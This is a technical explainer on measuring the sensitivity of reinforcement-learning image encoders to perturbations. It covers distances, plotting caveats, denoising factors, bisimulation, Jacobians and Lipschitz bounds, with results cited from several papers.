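| SAC from pixels | No | No | Highly sensitive to all three perturbations |
| SAC-AE | No | Yes | Highly sensitive to shifts |
| RAD | Yes | No | Sometimes unstable under erasing and noise |
| DrQ | Yes | No | Sometimes unstable under erasing and noise |
| CURL | Yes | Yes | Stable under all three |
| KSL | Yes | Yes | Stable under all three |

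The distances for SAC from pixels were so large that they fell outside the main plots. McInroe and colleagues conclude that the key is combining augmentation with an auxiliary task. They also describe KSL as generally the most consistent across checkpoints, although CURL's sensitivity to shifts changed less, by an average of 0.004 compared with 0.008 for KSL.

The pattern is plausible, but the result for shifts is weaker evidence than it looks. KSL and DrQ had trained on shifted images, and CURL had trained on random crops, which move the picture in much the same way. SAC-AE had not trained on shifts. Comparing DrQ with KSL under erasing and noise is more informative, because neither had trained on those perturbations. KSL was more stable under both, which is better evidence that its auxiliary task helps.

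The size of the noise is also unclear. The paper gives it as N(0, .15), where .15 may be a variance or a standard deviation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.15 is about 38 grey levels out of 255, which is visible grain. A variance of 0.15 is a standard deviation of 0.39, or about 99 grey levels, which would obscure much of the picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, either reading gives noise too faint to see. The appendix adds to the confusion because its table of changes between checkpoints has columns for translation, erasing and "flipping", but none for noise.

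There is a less obvious difficulty in how the paper defines the distance. It describes distances between several altered versions of an observation, and not between an altered version and the clean original. Suppose each version k moves the latent by m + eₖ, where m is the average displacement and eₖ varies from draw to draw. The distance between two altered versions is then

‖(m + e₁) − (m + e₂)‖ = ‖e₁ − e₂‖

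and m has dropped out. If the clean latent is (0, 0) and two noisy versions have latents (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the noisy versions are only 0.2 apart, but each is about 1 away from the clean latent. Noise over the whole picture could well act like this, since every draw adds the same amount of grain. An encoder could therefore do well on the test while noise carried all of its latents to a part of the latent space that the policy had never seen. This is why step 4 of the procedure compares each perturbed image with its own clean original.

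The test also uses raw Euclidean distances. All six encoders have the same limit of 14.1, but the test does not correct for how much of that range each one uses, so some of the gap between SAC from pixels and the rest could be a difference in scale.

Finally, nobody ran the agents on the perturbed images, so the test did not measure return under shifts, erasing or noise. McInroe and colleagues call KSL's encoders "more robust to perturbations", but they measured only sensitivity. Even on clean images, lower sensitivity did not always come with higher return. In the paper's main comparison after 100,000 steps of this task, CURL reached a return of 337, below RAD at 378 and DrQ at 442, although CURL's latents were more stable. KSL reached 730. All of these figures come from one task, with one robot and one kind of scenery, and the ranking might differ for a robot arm or a cluttered scene.

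### Why plots are weaker evidence

Many papers plot the latents instead of reporting a distance, or alongside one. The plot reduces 50 or more dimensions to two, and the information lost depends on the reduction method.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the latents vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and plots each latent's position along the two. Distances in the plot are real distances along those directions, but the plot doesn't show any movement a perturbation causes in the other 48 directions.

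McInroe and colleagues used PCA to examine how latents relate to reward. After 15,000 steps of training, a straight line could roughly separate KSL's high-reward latents from its low-reward ones in the plot, while DrQ's showed little order. They also fitted a linear regression to predict reward from the latents, and KSL's latents consistently gave the lower error.

Another popular method, t-SNE, is harder to interpret because it is designed to preserve which latents are near each other, but not the distances between them. It converts the distances from each latent to the others into probabilities that they are its neighbours, adjusting the width of each neighbourhood so that latents in crowded and sparse regions have about the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges points in the plane so that their neighbour probabilities match the original ones as closely as possible.

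*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that multiplying every distance by ten doesn't change the possible t-SNE plots, so t-SNE can't distinguish the two encoders in the example above. Adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change the possible plots either. Suppose the squared distance between latents is 1 within a group and 4 between groups, so latents in different groups are twice as far apart as latents in the same group. Adding 100 makes the squared distances 101 and 104, and latents in different groups are then only 1.5 per cent further apart than latents in the same group. Both sets of latents can produce the same picture of two well-separated clusters.

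The proof allows the altered data up to n − 1 dimensions for n points, so it doesn't apply exactly to thousands of latents with 50 numbers each. The result about scale needs no extra dimensions. Bergam and colleagues also found that t-SNE can absorb distant outliers into the main clusters, which is a serious fault when the outliers are the images on which an encoder fails. Earlier theory that they review guarantees that round, well-separated clusters in the data appear as clusters in the plot, but inferring the structure of the data from the plot is unsafe.

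A drone experiment shows how this affects claims about sensitivity. In *GaussFly*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder on 10,000 rendered images with a contrastive task and froze it before training the policy. They compared it with an encoder trained by reward alone, using the PPO algorithm. To perturb the images, they scaled the brightness by 0.5 to 1.5, shifted the hue by up to 0.5 in either direction and pasted coloured patches onto the background. In their t-SNE plots, the points for clean and perturbed images form tight, overlapping clusters for the contrastive encoder but are widely scattered for the PPO encoder. They interpret the clusters as invariance and the scatter as fragility.

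They report no distances between the latents, and these can't be read from the plots. The red and green dots can overlap without each green dot lying near its own red one. For example, if two clean images have latents A and B, and a perturbation sends the first image to B and the second to A, the red and green dots coincide perfectly even though both latents have moved the full distance between A and B. A collapsed encoder would also produce overlapping colours. The scatter in the PPO plot may partly reflect real differences between views along the drone's flight, which an encoder should preserve.

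The contrastive encoder's training also raises doubts, because it rewarded the encoder for giving an image and its mirror image similar latents. If the encoder did this perfectly, an obstacle on the left would have the same latent as one on the right. It evidently kept enough information for the drone to fly, since the drone reached its goal in 84 per cent of simulated trials in a new scene, against 51.5 per cent for PPO. But those trials did not use the altered brightness, hue and patches, so they can't confirm this interpretation of the plots. The contrastive loss already computes cosine similarities, and averaging them over the clean and perturbed pairs would have measured directly how similar the latents were, using the same images.

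UMAP, a related plotting method, needs similar caution. *VIGOR* uses it to show the walker's latents under changed backgrounds and lighting, and prints the agent's return below each plot so readers can at least compare the plot with the agent's behaviour. Freed and colleagues support their UMAP plots with nearest-neighbour probes. A probe of this kind suits perturbation tests well. It finds the clean latent closest to each perturbed one in the full latent space, and counts how often the two come from the same original image. A match within a few frames of the original should also count as a success, since neighbouring frames differ so little.

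## Measures that also check whether useful information is kept

An encoder that maps every image to the same latent would rank as the least sensitive by raw distance, even though it keeps no information about the image. Nearest-neighbour matching detects this failure because every clean latent is equally close to the perturbed one, so the perturbed image can't be matched to its original.

A distance can expose it too, if it comes with a yardstick from the same encoder. Let W be the average distance between the latents of two images that show the same state, such as one pose against a grey wall and a red wall. Let B be the average distance between the latents of images that show different states. The ratio is

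r = W / B

A good encoder has a ratio near 0. An encoder that outputs only the colour of the wall has a ratio near 1, because changing both the pose and the colour moves its latent no further than changing the colour alone. The constant encoder's ratio is 0/0, which is undefined, so it can't get the best score. The ratio also avoids the problem of scale, because multiplying every latent by ten multiplies both W and B by ten and leaves r unchanged.

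### Dividing by the distance between scenes

Gu and colleagues use this ratio with cosine distance:

R = mean d_C(φ(x), φ(x̃)) / mean d_C(φ(x), φ(y))

Here x̃ is a perturbed version of x, and y shows a different scene. The robot policy receives all its visual information through a latent of 32 vectors. During training, extra networks use this latent to predict the features that a frozen "teacher" network computes for future frames. The teacher therefore influences what the latent contains, although the finished policy runs without the teacher.

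Gu and colleagues compared three teachers. V-JEPA2 learned by predicting video, DINOv2 learned features that tell images apart, and VGGT learned the geometry of scenes. The policy trained with V-JEPA2 had the smallest ratio under all seven perturbations, with the clearest gaps for new textures and Gaussian blur. It also succeeded most often on altered tasks, though they claim only that the two are associated. The ratio describes the policy's latent, so it doesn't measure how far the teachers' own features would move.

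The choice of denominator matters because an encoder could separate two scenes well by their furniture and objects and still lose the position of the gripper. Suppose a new texture moves the latent by a cosine distance of 0.02, different scenes are 0.4 apart, and different gripper positions within one scene are only 0.02 apart. Dividing by the distance between scenes gives 0.05, which looks excellent. Dividing by the distance between gripper positions gives 1, so the texture moves the latent as much as a change in gripper position does. Reporting both ratios would reveal this problem.

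Ratios of cosine distances also look smaller than ratios of Euclidean distances. For latents of length one, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance. If a perturbation moves such latents by 0.2 and different scenes are 1.0 apart, the Euclidean ratio is 0.2, but the cosine ratio is 0.02/0.5, or 0.04. Both are valid, but one paper's cosine ratio isn't directly comparable with another's Euclidean ratio.

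### The denoising factor

The denoising factor of Luo and colleagues combines the same two kinds of distance in another way. It starts from an observation x, the anchor, which the agent collects while following its policy. A positive example x₊ shows the same task-relevant state with newly drawn noise, such as the same pose in front of another video frame. A negative example x₋ is another observation drawn at random from the same policy's data. The positive and negative scores are the average distances:

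Pos = E[d(φ(x), φ(x₊))]

Neg = E[d(φ(x), φ(x₋))]

The denoising factor is their difference divided by their sum:

DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

The experiments use Euclidean distance for d, with 16 positive and 16 negative examples for each anchor. If r = Pos/Neg, then DF = (1 − r)/(1 + r), so r and DF rank encoders identically when computed with the same pairs and the same distance.

Four made-up encoders show how the factor behaves:

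| Encoder | Pos | Neg | DF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.80 |
| Noisy | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.11 |
| Nearly collapsed | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| Good, with every latent divided by 100 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.80 |

The nearly collapsed encoder looks more than twenty times as stable as the good one by raw sensitivity (0.009 against 0.2). But its denoising factor is the lowest of the four, because changing the state moves its latent barely more than changing the noise does. The last encoder has an even lower positive score but keeps all its information, because only the scale of its latents has changed. Collapse therefore matters when the differences between states shrink relative to the noise.

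The formula allows values from −1 to 1, but negative values should be rare. If the noise is independent of the state and has the same distribution in the positive examples as in the anchors, two latents from different states are, on average, at least as far apart as two latents from the same state. This is a general property of Euclidean distance, so under these conditions the factor can fall below 0 only through sampling error. An encoder that records only the noise has a factor of about 0. A clearly negative factor suggests that the noise is stronger in the positive examples than in the anchors, or that the noise and the state are correlated in the test data.

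### What an average distance misses

The ideal encoder has a denoising factor of 1, but some bad encoders do too. For example, an encoder might have only two possible latents, one for a walker that is upright and one for a walker on the floor. The wall doesn't affect the latent, so Pos is 0. If the data contain both situations, Neg is above 0 and the denoising factor is 1, even though the latent doesn't include the position of either leg. Luo and colleagues' definition of perfect denoising requires every pair of different states to have different latents, but the denoising factor only averages over pairs.

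Confusion between rare states is easy to miss for the same reason. Suppose the walker is toppling forwards in 1 per cent of the images and backwards in another 1 per cent, and an encoder gives both the same latent. The walker needs opposite corrections in the two cases, so the mistake could end the episode. A random pair contains one of each with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0002. If all other pairs of states are 2.0 apart and Pos is 0.2, the shared latent lowers Neg from 2.0 to 1.9996 and the denoising factor from 0.81818 to 0.81815. With 1,000 anchors and 16 negative examples each, only about three of the 16,000 pairs would contain both kinds of fall.

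One remedy is to choose negative pairs whose states need different actions, and to report the smallest distances between paired states, or a low percentile of those distances, alongside the average. This requires knowing which actions the states need, for example from a trained expert.

### Whether neighbours call for the same action

Nearest-neighbour action purity checks more directly whether the encoder keeps useful information. For each image, it finds the nearest latents of other images and counts how often those images have the same recorded action as the first. The neighbours should come from other episodes, because consecutive frames usually share an action and almost any encoder gives them similar latents.

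Purity needs to be compared with the level expected by chance. If the robot moves forward in 90 per cent of the images and turns in the rest, two images picked at random have the same action 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). An encoder with a purity of 91 per cent therefore only halves the share of neighbours that have different actions, from 18 to 9 per cent.

Robot arms have continuous actions, which rarely match exactly, so Gu and colleagues compared paths of motion. For each of 256 latents, they found the most similar other latent and compared the recorded movements of the robot's hand over the following 32 steps. The average cosine similarity of the paths was 0.79 for the policy trained with V-JEPA2 as the teacher, 0.70 with DINOv2, 0.54 with no teacher and 0.48 with VGGT. With randomly chosen neighbours, it was 0.01.

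The DINOv2 latents grouped similar behaviour nearly as well as those trained with V-JEPA2, but new textures and blur moved them much further. An encoder can therefore keep the information needed for action without discarding the rest, so one needs both kinds of test.

Gu and colleagues also fitted linear models that predict the next 32 actions from the teachers' own features, and scored each by R², the share of the variation in the actions that it explains. With features averaged over the image, R² was 0.432 for V-JEPA2, 0.410 for DINOv2 and 0.270 for VGGT. With separate features for all 128 image locations, R² for V-JEPA2 rose to 0.591, and the best eight locations alone gave 0.551. Most of the information a linear model could use was therefore in eight of the locations. A distance over all 128 locations gives most of the weight to the other 120, so it could stay small even if a perturbation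 badly corrupted the features at those eight.

### Changing only the irrelevant part of the state

The negative examples in the denoising factor differ from the anchor in both state and noise. One can separate the two effects by holding one part fixed and changing the other. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, take the first half of this approach. They write h(s, ξ) for the encoder's output when the relevant state is s and the irrelevant part is ξ, and define the sensitivity at s as

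δ(s) = sup ‖h(s, ξ̃) − h(s, ξ)‖²

where "sup" is the largest value over all pairs ξ and ξ̃. In the walker example, this means photographing one pose against every possible background and taking the largest squared distance between any two latents. A tester can try only some of the backgrounds, so the measured maximum is a lower bound on the true one.

Lee and colleagues need this quantity to study latent action models, which learn from videos without a record of the actions. One network infers a short vector, the latent action, from two consecutive frames, and a second network predicts the later frame from the earlier one and that vector. Ideally the vector describes what the robot did. But if the background changes too, the second network can predict better when the vector also describes the background.

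Their analysis relates the strength of this interference to the encoder. Let ε be the part of the change between two frames' latents that comes from ξ. Then

E[‖ε‖² | s′] ≤ P(ξ′ ≠ ξ | s′) · δ(s′)

where s′ and ξ′ are the values in the later frame. If the background changes in 20 per cent of transitions and the sensitivity is 0.5, the average squared interference is at most 0.1. If the robot's own movement contributes a squared change of only 0.04, the background may dominate. This matters because a simple linear model of this kind keeps the largest changes, much as principal component analysis does. In simulations with such a model, the error in predicting the true action from the latent action grew both with the encoder's sensitivity and with the frequency of the changes.

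However, δ is 0 for a constant encoder, and multiplying all latents by ten makes it 100 times as large. Dividing δ by the average squared distance between different states with the same ξ would correct for scale and flag encoders that don't respond to the state at all.

Lee and colleagues point out that one network can shrink the latent action vector by any factor while the other undoes the change, so the vector's raw variation means little. In their simulations, they report its variance under changes in ξ′ divided by its squared length. This removes the effect of scale, but a collapsed vector can still appear extremely stable. For example, a vector that is always close to (100, 0), and that moves by about 1 whether the background or the action changes, gets a score near 0.0001. They also report the error in predicting actions, which would reveal such a failure. Both measures worsened as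 the background changed more often.

Lee and colleagues demonstrated the leak by swapping frames between robots. They used a dataset in which simulated robots of other designs perform the same movements as the original robot. They inferred the latent action from the original robot's current frame and another robot's next frame, then used it to predict the original robot's next frame. If the latent action contained only the movement, the prediction would show the original robot, but it resembled the other one. They scored predictions by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of how closely two images match. Compared with ordinary predictions for each robot, the swapped prediction scored 7.3 decibels lower against the original robot's true next frame but only 1.9 decibels lower against the other robot's.

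Lee and colleagues also recommend encoders with low sensitivity, but their evidence for this is less direct. Latent actions learned with DINOv2 features attended more to the objects being handled than those learned from raw pixels did. In a running task with changing colours and camera positions, training an encoder alongside the model improved control. They interpret this improvement as a sign of lower sensitivity, but they did not measure δ for that encoder.

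### Bisimulation as the ideal distance

The measures so far test a finished encoder. Several training methods instead specify how far apart two latents should be and adjust the encoder until the distances match. Their ideal is the bisimulation distance, which makes two observations close if they lead to similar rewards now and later, however different they look:

d(x₁, x₂) = max over a of [ |R(x₁, a) − R(x₂, a)| + γ W₁(d)(P(· | x₁, a), P(· | x₂, a)) ]

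For each action a, the first term compares the immediate rewards. The second compares the possible next observations using the Wasserstein distance W₁, which pairs the outcomes on both sides to minimize the average distance within pairs. That distance is d itself, so the definition is recursive. To compute d, one starts with d = 0 everywhere and applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

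A small example has one action, no randomness and γ = 0.99. Observations A and B both give a reward of 0. A leads to A′, which gives a reward of 1, and B leads to B′, which gives 0. A′ and B′ then lead to the same final state.

1. After the first round, d(A′, B′) = 1 and d(A, B) = 0, because only the immediate rewards count so far.
2. In the second round, d(A, B) = 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99.

The distance now includes the difference in reward one step later, so a slow lorry far down the road affects the distance before it affects the reward.

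Two images of the same pose with different walls have a distance d of 0, because their rewards are equal and W₁ can pair outcomes in which the robot again has the same pose. Luo and colleagues prove this for every task where the irrelevant part evolves by itself and doesn't affect the reward. An encoder whose latent distances equalled d would therefore remove the noise completely.

Taking the maximum over continuous actions is impractical, so the methods average over the current policy's actions instead. This weakens the guarantee because the policy may respond to the noise. Suppose the agent can collect a reward of 1 now or 1/0.99 one step later, which are worth the same with a discount factor of 0.99. A policy that collects immediately when the wall is grey and waits when it is red is still optimal. But its immediate reward is 1 for the grey image and 0 for the red one, so the two images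 have a positive distance even though they show the same state.

Sampling introduces another error. MICo avoids computing the Wasserstein distance W₁ and instead draws the next observations independently. If a state has two equally likely outcomes that are 1 apart, two copies of that state get different outcomes half the time. The sampled distance between the copies then averages 0.5 before discounting, while W₁ would be 0.

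### How uninformative rewards cause collapse

In the bisimulation distance, differences between observations come only from rewards. If every reward is the same, the first term is always 0. If D is the largest distance between any two observations, the second term is at most γD, so D ≤ γD. Since γ is below 1, D must be 0, and an encoder that matches this distance maps all observations to the same point.

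Training behaves the same way if the agent has only seen equal rewards, even when the task has other rewards to offer. The loss for a pair of images is roughly

(‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ · distance between predicted next latents)²

When all rewards are equal, a constant encoder makes all three terms of the loss 0, so the loss is at its minimum. Rare rewards raise it only slightly. If one image in 1,000 has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the rewards differ in about 0.2 per cent of random pairs, and the constant encoder's average loss is about 0.002. An encoder trained with this loss could therefore discard the information an agent needs to find a distant goal.

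Many of these methods therefore add self-prediction, which trains the encoder so that the current latent and action predict the next latent. An encoder that gives every image the same latent would also minimise this loss, since each latent would predict the next perfectly. Implementations reduce this risk by treating the next latent as a fixed target, so that training can't lower the loss by moving the target towards the prediction.

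With its usual starting values, layer normalisation prevents the latents from all shrinking to 0, because it gives a latent of k numbers a length of about √k, or 7.1 for 50 numbers. The latents could still all point in the same direction, so the distance between states is still worth measuring.

### Testing methods that learn a distance

Luo and colleagues tested how much such learned distances contribute. Their 370 task configurations consist of four groups:

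- 200 combine 20 tasks with ten levels of noise. The agent receives the true state as a list of numbers, with random numbers appended.
- 84 combine 14 image-based tasks with six backgrounds.
- 30 combine six tasks with five levels of noise, after a random matrix has mixed the state and the noise together.
- 56 combine the 14 image-based tasks with four kinds of background that change between training and testing.

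They compared two baselines with five methods that learn a distance. DBC is the method Zhang, McAllister and colleagues tested against natural video backgrounds, and DBC-normed also caps the length of the latent. MICo uses the sampled distance described above, while SimSR uses cosine distance, with latents of length one. RAP corrects the difference in rewards for the randomness of the policy's actions. The baselines were SAC and DeepMDP, which adds reward prediction and self-prediction to SAC. Each combination had 12 training runs for the numerical tasks and five for the image tasks.

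SimSR usually had the highest return and denoising factor on the numerical tasks, and RAP performed best on most image tasks. SAC and DeepMDP did well in both settings, and DBC was consistently the worst. RAP's lead is weak evidence about learned distances, because Luo and colleagues kept its published settings, which give the angle between latents a weight of only one millionth. They say this almost disables the metric learning.

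Layer normalisation turned out to matter more than most of the differences between methods. Luo and colleagues added it to the encoders on six numerical tasks with 32 noise numbers of standard deviation 8. Averaging their reported returns over the six tasks gives:

| Method | Learns a distance | Self-prediction | Without layer normalisation | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | No | 435 | 546 |
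| DeepMDP | No | Yes | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Yes | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | No | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | Yes | 776 | 772 |

With layer normalisation, DeepMDP more than doubled its return and matched SimSR, whose latents already had a fixed length. In one difficult task, where a robot finger must turn an object, DeepMDP's return rose from 168 to 926. But SAC's return fell from 635 to 535 in a task where a walker must run. Denoising factors also tended to rise with layer normalisation. The image encoders already used it, and removing it substantially lowered returns for every method.

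Self-prediction was the other main contributor to performance. When Luo and colleagues removed its influence on the encoder from a basic version of SimSR, performance on the noisy numerical tasks dropped sharply. It is also hard to attribute SimSR's success to an accurate bisimulation distance, because with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the true distances can be as large as 100, while the cosine distance SimSR uses never exceeds 2.

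The methods did worse when the random matrix mixed noise with the state. All seven lost a lot of return as the noise grew, although DeepMDP and SimSR lost less than the others. Every method also did poorly on new backgrounds if it had been trained with a single fixed picture, and new colour videos caused larger losses than new grey ones.

These comparisons still don't separate the effects of the individual losses, because the reward, self-prediction and distance losses all train the same encoder. Luo and colleagues therefore trained a second encoder on data from a SAC agent. This encoder did not control the robot, and only the loss under study updated its weights.

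When trained with only the distance loss, the second encoder removed some noise, but less than an encoder trained with only self-prediction. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction raised the denoising factor only slightly. Layer normalisation helped the self-prediction encoder a great deal and the distance-learning encoders modestly. MICo's denoising factor stayed low, as expected, because MICo gives two copies of the same state a positive distance.

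In the most informative comparison, adding a distance loss to agents that already used self-prediction and layer normalisation generally didn't improve the denoising factor. The distance loss also makes updates slower. On an image task, updating DBC took 2.03 times as long as updating SAC, compared with 1.44 times for DeepMDP. The main results of this isolated test come from the six numerical tasks, so they are weaker evidence about image encoders. They also don't rule out a benefit from a better approximation of the bisimulation distance, since all five methods approximate versions that depend on the policy.

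## Measuring the response to very small perturbations

A denoising factor or a distance ratio applies only to the perturbation used to compute it, such as a new wall colour. For each image, a single matrix predicts the encoder's response to any sufficiently small perturbation.

Let δ be a perturbation with one entry for each pixel value in the observation x. When δ is small, a smooth encoder behaves almost like a linear one:

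φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(x) + Jδ

Here J is the Jacobian of the encoder at x. Its entry Jₘₙ = ∂φₘ/∂xₙ is the rate at which latent number m changes as pixel value n changes. If that rate is 0.02, raising the pixel value by 0.1 raises the latent number by about 0.002. For the usual stack of three colour frames and a latent of 50 numbers, J has 50 rows, 63,504 columns and about 3.2 million entries.

### Random noise and the worst case

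Suppose each pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Latent number m then changes by about Σₙ Jₘₙδₙ. Squaring this sum produces products of the noise at pairs of pixels. Products from two different pixels average to 0, while δₙ² averages to σ². Adding up all the latent numbers gives

E‖Jδ‖² = σ² Σₘ Σₙ Jₘₙ² = σ² ‖J‖_F²

where ‖J‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The root-mean-square movement of the latent is therefore σ‖J‖_F.

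*Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026), a study of vision-language models, derives the same formula and points out that the result depends on the input. The same noise can shift one image's latent only slightly and another's by a large amount, so a tester needs to compute the norm for many images.

The worst case depends on the singular values of J, written s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. These are the factors by which J stretches a set of perpendicular directions in pixel space. With 50 latent numbers, at most 50 of them are above 0. Among all perturbations of length ε, the most damaging one points along the direction with the largest factor, so

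max ‖Jδ‖ = ε s₁

The Frobenius norm combines all the factors, since ‖J‖_F² = s₁² + s₂² + … .

If noise with σ = 0.01 is added to pixel values between 0 and 1, and the encoder has ‖J‖_F = 1 and s₁ = 0.5, the noise has a typical length of 0.01 × √63,504 = 2.52 but moves the latent by only about 0.01. A worst-case perturbation of the same length moves it by 2.52 × 0.5 = 1.26, which is 126 times as far, because it lies entirely along the most sensitive direction. Random noise is spread over 63,504 perpendicular directions, so its component along that direction is only about 0.01.

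The ratio of the two movements is √63,504 × s₁/‖J‖_F. Since s₁ is at least ‖J‖_F/√50, the linear formula gives a ratio of at least 35 for any encoder of this size. Stability under random noise is therefore poor evidence of stability under a perturbation that someone has searched for.

The Frobenius norm alone doesn't determine the worst case either. In the example, if one singular value is 1 and the rest are 0, the worst perturbation moves the latent by 2.52. If all 50 are equal, each is 0.14 and the worst perturbation moves the latent by 0.36. Random noise moves the latent by about 0.01 in both cases. Real encoders differ in this way. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) compares encoders trained for general image tasks, not reinforcement learning, and finds that CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE concentrate their sensitivity in a few directions, while Barlow Twins spreads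 it evenly.

### When the linear formula applies

The 1.26 in the example is an extrapolation using the linear formula, which may be far off for large changes. If the worst-case perturbation concentrated its length on 100 pixel values, each would change by about 0.25, a quarter of the full range. One can check the formula by applying the noise at two strengths, such as σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.005, and seeing whether the latent moves half as far at the lower strength. The noise shouldn't be too weak, because if the images are stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, rounding removes noise with σ = 0.001 at about 95 per cent of the pixel values.

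Many tests limit the change to each pixel value instead of the perturbation's total length. With a limit of 0.01 per value, the length is at most 2.52, reached only when every value changes by the full 0.01. In the example, such a perturbation could move the latent by at most 1.26, and usually by less, because the most sensitive direction rarely changes all pixels equally.

A red wall or a new background video changes many pixels by large amounts, so the Jacobian J at the clean image x may poorly predict the effect on the latent. But if x̃ is the image with the red wall, J(x̃ − x) is still the rate at which the latent starts to move as the wall fades in.

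The Jacobian has the same scale problem as raw distances. Multiplying every latent by ten multiplies J by ten, and a constant encoder has a Jacobian of 0. Dividing ‖J‖_F by the typical distance between latents of different states helps with both. The Jacobian also depends on the pixel units, and is 255 times smaller for the same encoder if pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1.

### Estimating the norms without forming the matrix

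Software for training neural networks can compute the product Jv for any vector v directly, without working out the entries of J. This costs little more than running the encoder. The Frobenius norm then takes three steps:

1. Draw a random vector v with one entry for each pixel value, each +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Compute Jv and square its length.
3. Repeat with new vectors, average the squares and take the square root.

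To see why this works, suppose there are two pixels and one latent number, and J = (3, 4). The vector (1, 1) gives 3 + 4 = 7, whose square is 49. The vector (1, −1) gives 3 − 4 = −1, whose square is 1. The other two possible vectors flip the signs of these results and so give the same two squares. The average square is 25, which equals 3² + 4² because the cross terms cancel, as they did for Gaussian noise.

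An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, applied this estimator to an encoder joined to a dynamics model. They also used a cruder version that needs only ordinary forward passes, replacing Jv with (φ(x + hv) − φ(x))/h for a small step h. Both estimates fell in all four tasks when the training images contained noise.

The number of random vectors needed depends on the singular values of J. With Gaussian vectors, a single draw estimates ‖J‖_F² with a relative standard deviation of about 140 per cent if one singular value dominates, and 20 per cent if 50 equal singular values dominate. Averaging 100 draws reduces these to 14 and 2 per cent.

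Computing J exactly is also practical for the encoder that outputs 50 numbers. One backward pass through the network, as used in training, gives one row of J, so 50 passes give the whole matrix. Random vectors save much more computation when the output is large, as with the 39,200 values from the convolutional layers.

To find the largest singular value s₁, one starts with a random v, computes Jv, multiplies the result by the transpose Jᵀ, rescales it to length one and repeats. The vector v gradually turns towards the perturbation that the encoder responds to most, and the length of Jv approaches s₁. The final v can be viewed as an image.

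These directions differ from image to image, but one can look for directions that many images share. *JLD* (2026), a study of how to measure visual similarity, averages the squared response over many images and positions and keeps the 64 directions to which an encoder's output responds most. It works with features inside the network instead of pixels and, like the random-vector method, doesn't need an explicit Jacobian.

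### Lipschitz constants and their bounds

The Jacobian describes one image at a time. A Lipschitz constant covers a whole set of images. For an encoder φ and a set X, it is the smallest number L for which

‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖ ≤ L ‖x₁ − x₂‖

for every pair of images in X. The global constant takes X to be all possible inputs, including pictures of pure static that no camera would record. A local constant takes X to be the neighbourhood of one image, such as everything within a distance of 0.1. If X contains the straight line between any two of its members, L equals the largest value of s₁ anywhere in X. An encoder with s₁ = 0.5 at a clean image and s₁ = 3 at a slightly noisy copy therefore has a local constant of at least 3.

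*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) notes that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large networks. In practice, researchers estimate upper and lower bounds instead. Searching for the pair of inputs with the largest ratio of output change to input change gives a lower bound, because a better search might find a pair with a larger ratio.

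The simplest upper bound on an encoder's Lipschitz constant is the product of the largest singular values of its layers' weight matrices. It is valid because functions such as ReLU and tanh never increase the distance between two numbers. But the bound is too large unless every layer receives its input along the direction it stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies two numbers by 2 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 2. Each layer's largest singular value is 2, so the bound is 4, but together the layers return the original numbers, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. If each of five layers contributed an unnecessary factor of 2, the bound would be 32 times too large. ReLU makes the bound even looser because it blocks some of the signals that the bound counts as passing through.

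Layer normalisation makes the bound even looser for the small encoder used in simulated control. It divides by the standard deviation of the 50 numbers, so it can greatly magnify differences when those numbers are nearly equal. Common implementations add 0.00001 to the variance, which limits the magnification to a factor of about 316 before the learned scales are applied. A bound over all inputs has to include that factor even if the standard deviation is close to 1 on every real image.

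### Building the limit into a policy

Barbara and colleagues used these bounds to build policies whose sensitivity can't exceed a chosen limit. They tested these policies on the video game Pong, where a policy moves a paddle based on greyscale images. Final scores range from −21 to 21. The limit covers the whole path from pixels to action outputs, so the experiment doesn't separately measure a latent representation.

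One design, spectral normalisation, divides each layer's weights by their largest singular value and scales the network to the chosen limit. Another, the Sandwich layer, constrains the combined effect of weights and activation functions, and individual layers can have norms above 1. The baseline was an unconstrained convolutional network (CNN).

| Policy | Guaranteed limit | Largest ratio found | Score on clean images | Random noise | Worst case, total length | Worst case, per pixel |
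|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | None | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 60 | 24.7 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 9.8 | 0.21 |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.9 | 19.5 | 35.0 | Over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

The last three columns give the average size of the smallest perturbation that made the policy lose, so higher is better. Each row averages four training runs. Barbara and colleagues searched for the change that most altered the policy's output at each step, not the one that lowered the score most, so a stronger attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation.

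If the size of the random noise is also a limit per pixel, as seems likely, the CNN tolerated random perturbations about 49 times as large as worst-case ones. Sandwich layers with a Lipschitz limit of 10 raised the tolerated worst-case perturbation more than fivefold, but the tolerated random noise less than twofold. This pattern is expected because a Lipschitz limit constrains the most sensitive direction.

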